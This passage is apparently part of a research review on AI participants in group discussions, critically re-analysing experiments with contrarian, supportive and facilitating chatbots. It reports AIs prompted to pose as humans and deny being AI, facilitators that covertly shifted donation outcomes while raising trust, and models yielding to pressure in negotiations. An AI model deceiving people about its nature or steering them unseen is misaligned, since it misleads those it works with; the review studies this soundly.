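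These counts also seem to contain an error. The averages for the relay groups are possible only if the data contain 13 junior records, but there were 12 juniors, so perhaps one appears twice. In a study this small, one extra record could noticeably change a result that was already borderline.

It is also unclear whether the extra typing appeared in the group chat. The earlier draft treats relayed messages as part of the junior's contribution. If the character counts include private messages, three private messages of about 43 characters each would account for the whole increase. If the message counts also include them, juniors posted only about 12 messages openly, compared with 15 without the AI. The relay would then have moved some of their dissent into the AI's messages, which the seniors were already inclined to ignore.

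## An experiment in which people did not know the contrarian was an AI

Seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment could ignore an objection because they knew an AI had posted it. Yan and colleagues prevented this by having the AIs pose as people. They studied 905 people in 572 three-member chat groups, some of which included one or two AIs. Each AI had either a supportive or a contrarian persona. A contrarian made people feel less safe and lowered their ratings of the discussion, but people who had worked with one also improved more on a reasoning problem. The large losses and the large gain came from different tasks, so they are not clear evidence of a trade-off. The contrarian was also rude, so it is hard to tell which effects came from its disagreement.

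### Kevin, Stuart and Bob

Each group worked on one of three tasks. The first was the plane-crash survival exercise. The second was an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car that carries one passenger and can't stop before it reaches ten pedestrians. Participants chose whether it should swerve and kill the passenger, stay on course and kill the pedestrians, or pick at random. The third task was to invent a film plot about the first artificial general intelligence.

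On all three tasks, people worked alone before and after a ten-minute group discussion, and the researchers compared each person's two answers.

In the chat, people and AIs all appeared under the names Kevin, Stuart and Bob. Some groups had three people, some had two people and one AI, and some had one person and two AIs. The prompts told the AIs to write casually, make small spelling mistakes and deny being an AI if anyone asked. Both personas followed the same timing rule:

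1. About every 25 seconds, give or take up to a quarter of that, the AI read the chat.
2. It then had a 50% chance of posting a message of up to 20 words.
3. After three messages in a row, it had to wait for someone else to write.

That is roughly one message every 50 seconds, or about twelve per discussion, and about three times the rate of Lee and colleagues' AI.

The supportive prompt instructed the AI to reply warmly, thank others, ask questions that invited them to contribute, and try to build consensus. It also allowed gentle disagreement. The contrarian prompt instructed the AI to be blunt, challenge or dismiss suggestions, interrupt consensus and assert its own view, but did not instruct it to give reasons.

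### Large losses on one task, a large gain on another

The best-known results compare groups of two people and one AI with all-human groups, and are given in standard deviations. The contrarian AI lowered psychological safety by 0.67 and discussion quality by 0.86. The supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 and had no reliable effect on psychological safety. The contrarian's coefficient for individual improvement on the survival task was +0.88.

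Like the −0.67 for safety, both figures for quality apply only to the film-plot task. The averages that Yan and colleagues give for each task make it possible to work out the rest:

| Difference from all-human groups | Film plot | Ethical dilemma | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian: psychological safety | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Contrarian: discussion quality | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
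| Contrarian: individual improvement | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.85 |
| Supportive: psychological safety | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Supportive: discussion quality | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| Supportive: individual improvement | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.39 |

The survival figure used here, 0.85, is the direct comparison with all-human groups (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.19). The 0.88 figure is an interaction term, which measures how much more the contrarian helped on the survival task than on the film plot, where it made almost no difference.

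People who discussed the film plot with a contrarian therefore felt less safe and gained nothing. Those who ranked survival items with one improved more, and their discussions scored about as well as those of all-human groups. They may have felt somewhat less safe, but the margin of error around −0.31 just includes zero. The −0.67 and +0.88 figures come from different tasks, so quoting them together suggests a trade-off that no group in the experiment experienced.

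The results don't show that the contrarian was harmless outside the film-plot task, because the estimates for each task are imprecise. The differences between tasks in its effect on safety and quality are also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Averaged over all three tasks, one contrarian lowered both safety and quality by about a third of a standard deviation. This average is roughly half as large as either headline figure and is probably a better summary.

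The losses also look smaller on the original scales. On the film-plot task, the median safety score among people who worked with one contrarian was 35 out of 49, an average of 5 per question on a seven-point scale. With a supportive AI, the median was about 40. People who worked with a contrarian felt less safe than others did, but most did not feel unsafe. Median discussion quality was 3.67 out of 5 in all-human groups and between 3.00 and 3.33 in groups with contrarians.

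One exclusion could hide some of the harm. The researchers removed 67 people who sent fewer than five messages and whose messages were very short. They don't report how many of these people were in groups with a contrarian. If the contrarian discouraged some people from talking, the results leave out those it discouraged most.

It isn't clear why the film plot suffered most. People build a story by adding to one another's ideas, and no expert answer can settle whether an idea is good, so a dismissive reply may feel more personal. By contrast, people discussing who should die in a car crash presumably expect some disagreement.

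### When two of the three members were AIs

With two AIs in the group, some effects lost statistical significance, but most didn't get much smaller. On the film-plot task, two contrarians lowered discussion quality by 0.75 and two supportive AIs raised it by 0.64. Neither effect was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, mainly because the estimates were less precise. Two contrarians also lowered safety by 0.88, which was still barely significant after correction (p = 0.049).

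The other tasks are more informative. Two contrarians lowered safety by about 0.58 on the ethical dilemma and 0.60 on the survival task, much more than a single contrarian did. A person with one contrarian still had another human in the chat who might agree with them, but a person with two had nobody, much like the participants in Asch's experiments who faced a unanimous majority.

Some groups had one AI of each kind. On the film-plot task, people in these groups felt about as safe as those in all-human groups (+0.05), so one friendly member may make a hostile one bearable. But on the survival task, they felt less safe than those in all-human groups (−0.44). Each figure comes from only 30 people, and neither pattern is reliable enough to design a system around.

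The survival gain halved to 0.43 with two contrarians and was no longer significant after correction. Two supportive AIs produced a gain of 0.62, which was significant after correction.

### Why people's survival rankings improved

People in every kind of group with an AI improved more on the survival task than people in all-human groups, by between 0.39 and 0.85, which weakens the case that dissent made people think harder. People with one contrarian AI improved the most, but their advantage over people with one supportive AI was 0.46 and was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.126). The experiment therefore provides fairly convincing evidence that people improved more with a contrarian AI than with a third person, but much weaker evidence that being contrarian was the reason.

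The all-human groups also did unusually badly. Their members improved by 0.39 standard deviations less than the average for the task, which accounts for nearly half of the 0.85 difference.

The AI may simply have known the answers. The exercise dates from at least 1987 and many researchers have used it, so the expert ranking could well have been in the model's training data. The experts ranked a cigarette lighter without fluid first, because its spark can start a fire. A contrarian that kept insisting on the lighter would improve people's rankings even if nobody thought any harder. Such a contrarian would resemble the fully informed AI in Zercher and colleagues' experiment more than a devil's advocate. The researchers could check this by looking at whether people moved the particular items the AI argued for, but they don't report such an analysis.

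Some evidence supports the more flattering explanation. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, analysed the survival-task chats of 212 people. Contrarians prompted more critical elaboration and more negotiation over conflicting views. People who reasoned better improved more, but how much people said did not predict their improvement. The contrarians' objections could have improved people's reasoning, but people who reason well may improve more whoever they talk to.

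### What people did after a challenge

*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* is one of three companion papers, each covering one of the tasks. They probably use much of the same data as the main study. The papers on the film plot and the dilemma have 90 and 93 people in all-human groups, exactly as many as the main study has for those tasks. The overlap isn't certain, though, because both papers describe their participants as university students, and only 61 of the 905 people in the main study gave that as their occupation. For now, the three papers are best treated as a closer look at one experiment rather than as three replications.

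*Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), the film-plot paper, shows most clearly how the contrarian changed a conversation. It classified 2,879 messages by whether they proposed an idea, elaborated on or challenged one, agreed, combined several ideas, reflected on progress or were off-task. The AIs ran on GPT-5 and had the same prompts as in the main study.

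In 38% of the contrarian's groups, someone proposed an idea, someone challenged it, and someone later combined several ideas into one proposal, compared with 13% of all-human groups. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the challenges helped people combine ideas. The method doesn't require the three messages to be consecutive, so an AI that challenges something every minute makes the sequence more likely in any group where someone combines ideas. Only 57 messages in the whole dataset combined ideas. The same sequence with agreement in place of the challenge was equally common in the contrarian's groups, at 38%.

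Less encouragingly, the AI's objections more often led to further objections, many of which it posted itself, whereas people who objected to each other tended to get back to writing the story. In all-human groups, the message right after a challenge was 17 percentage points more likely to be a new idea and 8 points more likely to be an elaboration. In groups with a contrarian, it was 18 points more likely to be another challenge. The contrarian did not make the film plots more creative, at least on an automated measure of how widely a text's ideas range.

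*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) found that contrarian AIs slightly broadened the range of moral considerations people raised when discussing the ethical dilemma. Supportive AIs did more to increase the share of claims that came with both reasons and qualifications. Neither had much influence on people's final choices, which depended mostly on their initial positions.

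### Rudeness or disagreement?

The contrarian's prompt offers "really?" and "not convinced" as examples of how to reply. If someone in the survival task wants to rank the compass third, the reply "really? not convinced" gives them nothing to think about and is likely to make them regret having spoken. An objection that a compass won't help because nobody knows where the nearest town is would give them a reason to consider, and would be less likely to make them regret speaking.

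The AI's language reflected those instructions. Yan and colleagues measured it with LIWC, a program that counts how often a text uses words from categories such as positive emotion or politeness. Contrarians used more negative-emotion and moralising words than people did, by 0.62 to 0.73 standard deviations, and their tone was less positive. They did not reliably use more words about conflict. The experiment therefore tested disagreement combined with a negative, moralising tone, so its results can't be attributed to disagreement alone.

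The comparison with all-human groups also does not isolate the effect of the persona, because each AI took the place of a person, leaving groups with one AI only two people to contribute ideas. Comparing the two personas partly addresses this, since both kinds of group had two people and one AI on the same timing rule. Discussion quality was lower with the contrarian than with the other persona on all three tasks, by 1.45 on the film plot, 0.78 on the dilemma and 0.77 on the survival task. Safety was also lower, by 0.82, 0.42 and 0.31 respectively.

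These gaps can come only from the personas or from chance, but they don't show that the contrarian did harm. On the dilemma and the survival task, contrarian groups scored about the same as all-human groups, and almost all of the gap in quality came from higher scores in groups with a supportive AI. The supportive AI was friendlier than the contrarian, agreed more and asked people for their views, and any of these differences could have raised the scores.

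The scoring works against the contrarian, because a third of the marks were for progress towards a synthesis. An AI told to interrupt consensus will tend to get fewer of those marks than one told to build it, whether or not it helps people think. The published results give only the combined score. Separate scores for each part of the rubric, based only on what the people wrote, would show how much of the −0.86 remains once this bias is removed.

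To separate the effects of tone and dissent, researchers would need to test polite and rude versions of both an AI that disagrees and an AI that agrees. Yan and colleagues tested roughly two of these four, rude disagreement and polite agreement. Lee and colleagues' counterargument system is close to polite disagreement, and juniors who used it felt neither more nor less safe than without an AI. That comparison involves only 12 juniors, who also knew they were dealing with an AI, but it is compatible with rudeness having caused much of the harm.

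### What the mediation analysis leaves unexplained

Yan and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether the AI's choice of words explained its effects. This method divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Here the intermediate steps were nine LIWC measures of the AI's language. The analysis covered only groups with at least one AI, so it compared contrarian AIs with supportive ones, not with people.

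For each measure, the calculation multiplies two numbers. Take positive-emotion words and discussion quality:

- Groups whose AIs were all contrarian scored 1.607 standard deviations lower on the AI's positive-emotion words than groups whose AIs were all supportive.
- With the persona and the other language measures held constant, each additional standard deviation of positive emotion went with discussion quality 0.258 higher.
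- The product, −0.415, is the indirect effect through positive emotion.

Adding up all nine products gives the total indirect effect, and what remains is the direct effect.

| Effect of contrarian instead of supportive AIs | Through the nine language measures | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality | −0.25 (95% interval −0.51 to 0.02) | −0.89 |
| Psychological safety | −0.09 (95% interval −0.34 to 0.16) | −0.56 |

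The language measures account for about a fifth of the difference in quality and a seventh of the difference in safety, though either share could be zero. Positive emotion had the clearest link with quality, and negative emotion had little link with it. Perhaps the contrarian lowered the quality of discussions more by lacking warmth than by complaining. Only conflict words had a detectable link with safety, and it was small (−0.06).

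The researchers conclude that the contrarian reduced safety mainly through "non-linguistic or unmeasured relational processes", and suggest disrupted turn-taking or violated expectations. "Unmeasured" is fair, but "non-linguistic" is hard to accept because participants had only the AI's messages and their timing to go on. Both personas followed the same timing rule, so nearly all the differences between the contrarian and supportive AIs must have been in the text.

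Word counts can't show whether a message rejects the idea someone has just offered, ignores a question or gives a reason. "idc" (I don't care) is plainly dismissive, but a count of emotional words may not register it. The large direct effect could therefore come from dissent, from dismissiveness the program didn't detect, or from both. The researchers randomly assigned the personas but not the wording within each persona, so even the link with positive emotion is only a correlation. An AI may express more positive emotion when a discussion is already going well.

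### Who noticed the AI

After the chat, participants labelled each teammate as human, AI or not sure. They labelled 31% of the AIs as AI, but also 28% of the humans, so most of the correct AI labels were probably guesses. They labelled 52% of the AIs and 56% of the humans as human. Detection didn't differ reliably between tasks or personas, so the contrarian's rudeness didn't make it noticeably easier or harder to identify as an AI.

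To see whether detection changed the results, the researchers scored each participant by adding the shares of AI and human teammates the person had identified correctly, then subtracting 1. They adjusted the score for groups that had no AIs or no other humans. Including it in the model barely changed the estimates. On the film plot, the contrarian's effect on safety went from −0.671 to −0.670 and its effect on quality from −0.856 to −0.853. Yan and colleagues call this separation of influence from awareness the "social blindspot".

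But the score is a poor measure of awareness. In a group with two people and one AI, each person judges one human and one AI, so someone who suspects both teammates gets the same score as someone who suspects neither. In an all-human group, a high score only means believing that everyone is human, and in a group with two AIs, it only means believing that everyone else is an AI.

A further test did find that the effects on safety and satisfaction varied with the detection score (p = 0.003 and p < 0.001). A smaller drop in safety among people who had spotted the contrarian would suggest that disclosure helps, but the follow-up figures that should show whether this happened can't be right. The reported difference in safety between the personas is 38.80 points, on a questionnaire where the largest possible difference is 42, and it is exactly the same for every task and for both good and poor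 detectors. It looks like an average score entered where the difference should be. The appendix also sometimes describes the detection score as a measure of depressive symptoms, presumably because it shares the initials BDI with a well-known depression questionnaire. These errors don't affect the main results, but they leave open whether spotting the AI changed its effect.

### Would an openly artificial contrarian do the same?

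Even a sound analysis of who detected the AI would be weak evidence about the effects of disclosing it. Participants guessed after the discussion, so a bad experience could have made them suspect a teammate was an AI, rather than the suspicion causing the bad experience. Beginning to suspect Stuart in the eighth minute is also very different from reading at the start that Stuart is a program whose job is to object.

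Telling people that Stuart was an AI seems likely to reduce the harm to safety. People who took Stuart for a dismissive colleague had good reason to give a low rating. If they had known it was a machine, they might have found it irritating without concluding that a colleague thought little of them. But some harm might remain. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, everyone knew the devil's advocate was an AI, and people still gave their human teammates lower ratings.

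The gain on the survival task could be larger or smaller if people knew the contrarian was an AI. Some people would ignore its objections, as the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study did. Others might trust an AI's views on lighters and compasses more than a stranger's, and copy them.

Ten minutes is also too short to show how people adapt. A team that worked with the same contrarian every week might learn to laugh at it, ignore it or avoid the chat altogether. Participants completed the safety questionnaire before they learned that some teammates had been AIs, so their scores don't include any loss of trust from finding out. This matters most when someone secretly places AI accounts among people, as has happened in online forums, which is the situation this experiment most resembles. For a company that openly adds an AI to its hiring chat, the more useful warning is about the prompt, because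 twelve curt dismissals in ten minutes are a poor test of whether three colleagues would benefit from one good objection.

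## Experiments with AI participants that do not argue against the group

A team that adds an AI dissenter to its chat gets objections, but also another participant that takes up turns, draws replies and changes what people talk about. Many experiments with AI dissenters compared them mainly with having no AI, so the effects they found could come from the objections or from the extra participant. Experiments that gave the AI some other role help to separate the two. If a friendly AI also makes people feel left out, dissent may not be the cause. And if an AI can get a quiet colleague to share what she knows just by asking, the team may not need a dissenter.

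### A talkative peer with little to add

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, Nia Nixon, Jaeyoon Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 33 groups of undergraduates whether to send a rescue team after a climber stranded near a summit as a storm was building. Seventeen groups had three students each. The other 16 had two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had instructions to behave like a peer instead of an assistant. Groups had about 18 minutes to discuss the decision by text chat. Partway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

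The researchers scored the chats with a program that compares each person's messages with their own earlier ones and with everyone else's. Responsivity is how much a person picks up on what teammates have written, and social impact is how much teammates pick up on what that person has written.

The AI talked the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' and less substance per turn. Students in these groups were on average about a third less responsive than students in all-human groups (0.065 against 0.098) and had less social impact (0.068 against 0.099), according to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026). They also felt a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), although this difference was only borderline significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is firmer that they felt voice and influence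 were less equal.

Students said they felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation, with a correlation of −0.52. With only 16 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03, so the correlation could be very strong or close to zero. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that the study did not vary how much the AI talked. The AI may have talked more in groups where the students had little to say to each other.

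The gap between the two kinds of group did not detectably grow during the session, and Nixon and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage is "immediate rather than emergent", though the study had too few groups to rule out a moderate increase. If the disadvantage does appear in the first few minutes, an AI dissenter could cause it before raising any objection.

This offers another explanation for the low ratings of teammates' information in Chiang and colleagues' experiment. They suspected that the AI's constant arguing lowered the ratings, but its constant posting alone might have done so, because it left teammates less room to respond to one another.

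Other studies also suggest that an AI can draw people's attention away from their colleagues. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people discussing ethical questions in mixed groups often addressed their clarifications and criticisms to the AI participants, and so talked less to one another. They also felt less social pressure, because the discussion could continue without them. Less pressure could make the third colleague in the hiring chat more comfortable, but would also make it easier for her to say nothing.

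How closely people attend to an AI peer is less clear. In Nixon and colleagues' groups, the AI's social impact did not differ significantly from the students'. But *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), which also compared groups of three people with groups of two people and an AI, found that groups took up people's ideas more than the AI's. One suggested reason is that people often accept an AI's contribution without discussing it. That would be a problem for an AI dissenter, because an objection is useful mainly if it starts a discussion.

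### Replacing a colleague or adding a machine

Nixon and colleagues used an AI in place of a third student, whereas companies usually add an AI to a team's chat without removing anyone. Some of the drop in belonging may therefore have come from having one human teammate instead of two.

The same problem affects responsivity. If students respond equally often to each human teammate, a student with two human teammates will respond to people twice as often as a student with one, even if the AI changes nothing. Averaging over teammates would avoid this bias, but smaller groups also talk differently in other ways. The researchers acknowledge the problem. Group size doesn't easily explain why each student participated less in the groups with an AI, since two people sharing a conversation would normally have more room to talk than three.

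The existing comparison tests whether this AI was as good for the group as a third student. To find out whether adding the AI did harm, researchers would need to compare these groups with pairs of students who had no AI. *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, had a similar result. Members of all-human teams reported learning more from each other and considering ideas more inclusively than members of teams with an AI.

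This AI may also have been an unusually poor replacement. Graffius notes that its settings limited each message to 50 tokens, a few dozen words, and that it had the same persona in every group. It also ran on a lightweight model that was already behind the best models when the students used it. An AI with more to contribute might have taken up as much of the conversation and left people more satisfied with it, or it might have crowded them out even more.

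Yan and colleagues' supportive persona is evidence that a talkative AI doesn't always do this harm. It also replaced a person and posted about once every 50 seconds, yet people who worked with it felt no less safe than people in all-human groups. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because feeling safe is different from feeling that one belongs, and Yan and colleagues' participants didn't know which teammates were AIs. But together they make it hard to give a single estimate of the harm from having an AI in the chat.

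### How an assistant's words spread

An AI can also change a discussion through the words and topics it introduces. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tested this in two experiments.

In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to write replies to five customer complaints. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that suggested either warm, empathetic replies or formal ones that followed company guidelines. Each participant then discussed the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. The researchers counted how many words in each of the participant's remarks had also appeared in the AI's text. To allow for words that anyone would use when discussing complaints, they repeated the count with text that the other version had shown to someone else.

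An average remark shared 3.00 words with the participant's own AI text and 2.79 with the other text (p = 0.019). People carried some of the AI's wording into a conversation where the AI was no longer present, but only about one extra word in every five remarks. Riedl and colleagues describe the effect as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word remark, which is much larger than the difference between those averages.

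The second experiment is closer to group deliberation. Twenty teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the hidden rules of a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. A voice assistant called the Puzzle Master interrupted at fixed intervals with recorded messages. Some teams got useful hints, and others got misleading clues or facts they already knew. The voice was either a professional actor's or a synthetic one.

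After the assistant mentioned one of the puzzle's main objects, teams used the assistant's term for that object about 6 percentage points more often compared with objects it had not mentioned. They also talked more about whatever it had just mentioned. This happened even though 77% of participants did not consider the assistant part of the team.

The shift in attention matters most for AI dissent. If mentioning something is enough to make a group discuss it, an AI that objected in favour of the second applicant could help simply by naming her. An AI that instead asked what everyone knew about her might help as much without telling anyone they were wrong.

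Riedl and colleagues also counted pronouns as a sign of cohesion. Teams with a useless, synthetic-voiced assistant seemed the most cohesive, while teams whose equally useless assistant sounded human rarely said "we". The researchers suggest that people unite more easily against an obvious machine because a human-sounding one is harder to treat as an outsider. An openly artificial dissenter might then bring a team together, perhaps by giving it something to unite against. But each version had only five teams, and the comparison uses total pronoun counts, so one or two talkative teams could have produced the pattern. These assistants also gave useless hints rather than reasoned objections, so the result may not apply to dissenters.

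The evidence that the assistant changed how well members agreed on strategy is weaker than it looks. The test statistic would normally give a p-value of about 0.002, but the paper reports 0.041. The test also treats the 69 participants as independent, although teammates heard the same messages and talked to each other for 40 minutes.

Neither experiment included a condition without an AI, so they can't show what an AI's presence does. They do show that the content of its messages matters, and that people respond to an assistant they don't much trust. The Puzzle Master was a set of recordings, half of them in a human voice. Riedl and colleagues accept that printed instructions would probably have similar effects, so it is doubtful that this kind of influence has much to do with AI.

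### Drawing out facts without taking a side

One argument for an AI dissenter is that it gets people to mention facts they would otherwise keep to themselves. Alsobay and colleagues tested whether an AI could do this without disagreeing with anyone.

The researchers gave 1,475 people, in 281 groups, a hidden-profile task about which of three fictional cities should host an international sporting event. Each city had ten facts, scored +1 if positive and −1 if negative, which gave Eldoron a total of 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers divided the facts so that every member's notes favoured Myloria, with a score of 3 against 1 or 2 for Eldoron. Groups of five had ten minutes to discuss the choice.

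Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder at the start that people might have different information. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. Facilitators had no facts about the cities. They were told to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. Human facilitators made no detectable difference. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, as in "Red, we haven't heard from you", compared with 25% for human facilitators. Most of the extra facts seem to have come from the members who contributed least.

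The table shows how much this helped the groups. The researchers worked out which city the discussion favoured by adding up the scores of the facts that members had mentioned.

| Help | Every member shared a fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

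With GPT-4o, the discussion favoured Eldoron in 63% of groups, but only 23% of groups chose it. The extra facts hardly changed which city was ahead, since the discussion favoured Eldoron in 60% of groups with no help. Most of the failures therefore came from how people used the facts. Each additional point for Myloria roughly halved the odds that a group would choose Eldoron over Myloria, while each additional point for Eldoron raised those odds by only about half. Members seem to have given more weight to evidence about the city they had favoured from the start.

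Correct choices were about 9 percentage points less common with GPT-4o than with no help, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23 points lower to 6 points higher. A large benefit from facilitation is therefore unlikely, at least for this facilitator and task, but the experiment can't establish that facilitation did harm.

This leaves a fairly specific job for a dissenter. When a group has listed more points for Eldoron but is about to choose Myloria, it needs someone to point out that its own list favours Eldoron, rather than ask for more information. The researchers kept the facilitator from recommending a choice because they wanted the group to feel that the decision was its own.

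The facilitator experiment also shows that an AI can post a great deal without lowering people's opinion of their group. The AI averaged seven messages of 79 words each, about 550 words in ten minutes. Participants found it more distracting than a human facilitator, but rated their group and their workload about the same as people with no facilitator did. Unlike Nixon and colleagues, Alsobay and colleagues added the AI without removing anyone. The AI also spent much of its time directing attention to the people in the chat instead of offering opinions. Either difference could explain why it didn't lower participants' ratings of their group.

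Asking a quiet member directly is an alternative to waiting for an AI to object first, though it probably works better for bringing out facts than fears. If the third colleague has stayed quiet because her contract is up for renewal, a public message asking what she thinks may only put her on the spot. The experiment didn't test this, because members of its groups had no power over each other.

### Facilitation that people liked and that moved the money

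People's approval of an AI can also be misleading when the AI doesn't dissent. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which a total of 879 people, in groups of three, divided a donation budget between charities. The money was real, and the researchers paid out $7,200.

 One study, with 204 people, compared three language models as facilitators. The other, with 675, compared several styles of facilitation with no facilitator.

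Facilitation did not significantly improve consensus in either study, but participants consistently preferred it. The main reason they gave was that it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal.

The facilitators also changed the share of money going to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, or $55 of a $1,000 budget. That is the largest shift among several charities and facilitators, so a typical one was probably smaller. More worryingly, people reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI steered the outcome. According to *Out of sync* (2026), an AI teammate can also change the moral decisions that groups reach in a single session.

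An AI without a dissenting role can therefore still push a group in one direction. When an AI objects openly, people can see which way it is pushing and argue back. It is much harder for them to notice a facilitator summarising one charity's merits slightly more warmly than another's.

These results also weaken the evidence from satisfaction ratings. Juniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied when the AI posted counterarguments than when there was no AI. They may have valued the counterarguments or just liked having an AI that seemed to make the discussion fairer. An AI that only summarised both sides might have pleased them as much. Asking people which arrangement they would choose again may not help either, because Alsobay and colleagues found that participants mostly preferred whatever they had just experienced, including having no facilitator.

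### Reflecting with an AI before the discussion

Li and colleagues kept the AI out of the group chat. Each of their 1,173 participants prepared alone for seven minutes, then discussed a policy with two others. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, and police use of live facial recognition.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of preparation, then formed 391 groups of people who had prepared in the same way. Some people talked to a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and consider how an opponent might reason. The researchers told the chatbot to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Others answered much the same questions in writing, without an AI. The rest watched an unrelated video.

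Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the adapted Discourse Quality Index than groups that had watched the video. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had prepared in writing, which did no better than the video groups, so the questions alone don't seem to have been enough to raise scores. Perhaps people answer a chatbot's follow-up questions more thoroughly than they fill in a form.

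It isn't clear which aspects of the discussion improved. Justifications, respect for counterarguments and efforts to find agreement all scored somewhat higher than in the video groups, but none of these differences was significant on its own. The policy questions also had no correct answer, so better discussion doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

The benefit was largest where members disagreed. In groups with at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy, the chatbot raised quality by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the video. In the 88 groups without opposing views, quality was similar across all kinds of preparation. This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears that the chatbot helps more when members disagree, because only about 30 groups without opposing views received each kind of preparation. About three-quarters of the 88 groups also discussed public broadcasting,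 so the topic could explain the difference.

If the pattern is real, private reflection and AI dissent suit different groups. Reflecting with the chatbot helps people who disagree to do it better, but it made no visible difference in groups whose members agree too readily, which are the groups dissent is supposed to help. A team worried about heated arguments might try the chatbot first, while a team that never argues would have more reason to try a dissenter.

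But reflection may also create some disagreement. After talking to the chatbot, 30% of people changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. About 14% switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 6% of the video group. By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by similar amounts, so the chatbot mainly made its users reconsider earlier.

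If one of the three hiring colleagues talks to such a chatbot and begins to doubt the favourite, she enters the meeting as an authentic dissenter. Research on human groups suggests that authentic dissenters are more effective than assigned ones. But she still has to voice her doubt, and she might not do so in front of two senior colleagues. Li and colleagues don't report whether people whose opinions changed in private told their group.

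The chatbot also involved some dissent, since it asked people to imagine the opposing case, but it did not argue that case in front of the group. The experiment suggests that people can benefit from considering an objection without having to answer an AI that raises it. Researchers would need to test both approaches on the same policies to find out whether this works better than an AI dissenter.

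### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared the same AI with and without objections while keeping it equally talkative and polite. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of an AI dissenter's effect comes from the dissent.

In the hiring chat, a neutral version of the AI could write that the second applicant has already run a similar project. Another version could give the same fact and add that it makes the group's favourite look like the wrong choice. Both would post messages of the same length and friendly tone at the same moments. A third set of groups, with the same number of people, would have no AI. Comparing the two AI versions would show the effect of the objection, and comparing the neutral version with no AI would show the effect of everything else the AI brought, including the fact about the applicant.

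What a designer should change depends on whether the harm comes mainly from the AI's presence or from its objections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that psychological safety averages 5.6 without an AI, 5.2 with the neutral version and 5.1 with the objecting one. Most of the harm would then come from having the AI in the chat, so making it agree more often would barely help, and it would be better to make it post less. If the average with the neutral version were 5.5 instead, the objections would be the main problem.

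Existing experiments come close to isolating the effect of dissent. Yan and colleagues gave their supportive and contrarian personas the same timing, but the supportive one was warm and the contrarian one was rude. The system in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* already chooses between devil's advocacy and other kinds of message, so researchers could run it with and without devil's advocacy. They would have to replace each missing objection with another message of similar length, because otherwise the version without objections would also send less text.

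Participants may hear disagreement in a message that was meant to be neutral. If two people prefer one applicant, any praise of another can sound like an objection. Researchers would need to ask participants afterwards whether they thought the AI had disagreed with them. Objections also tend to draw replies, so an AI that answers every reply would talk more when it dissents. Having the AI speak on a fixed schedule would prevent that.

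The experiment would need about 175 groups per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions. Chiang and colleagues had between 17 and 28 groups for each version of their devil's advocate.

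## Whether AI objections are sound and whether people heed them

Even if an objection has an effect beyond that of adding a participant, the effect may not be good. In the hiring chat, the AI's message informs the group only if the AI objects more often when the group prefers the wrong applicant, and if the three colleagues respond to the message's content. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately, the first on models and the second on individuals using an AI.

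### Objecting and then giving in

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models in small teams. One teammate followed a script whose fixed lines depended on whether the tested model complied, challenged or hedged. The other teammates were language models. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, so its failures mostly reflect how it worked with the team.

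The best of these models speak up when they have clear evidence of wrongdoing. In some tasks, a teammate falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along with it. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported it almost every time. They also passed at least 93% of the tests in which a teammate pressed for an unsafe shortcut.

The models did much worse in negotiations. Each model had to split resources such as food and firewood with a teammate, and was told to find the split worth the most to both sides combined. The flagship models always found it when working alone. They settled for a weaker offer in 6% of runs with a cooperative teammate, and in 81% with one who pushed, tried to make them feel guilty and threatened to walk away.

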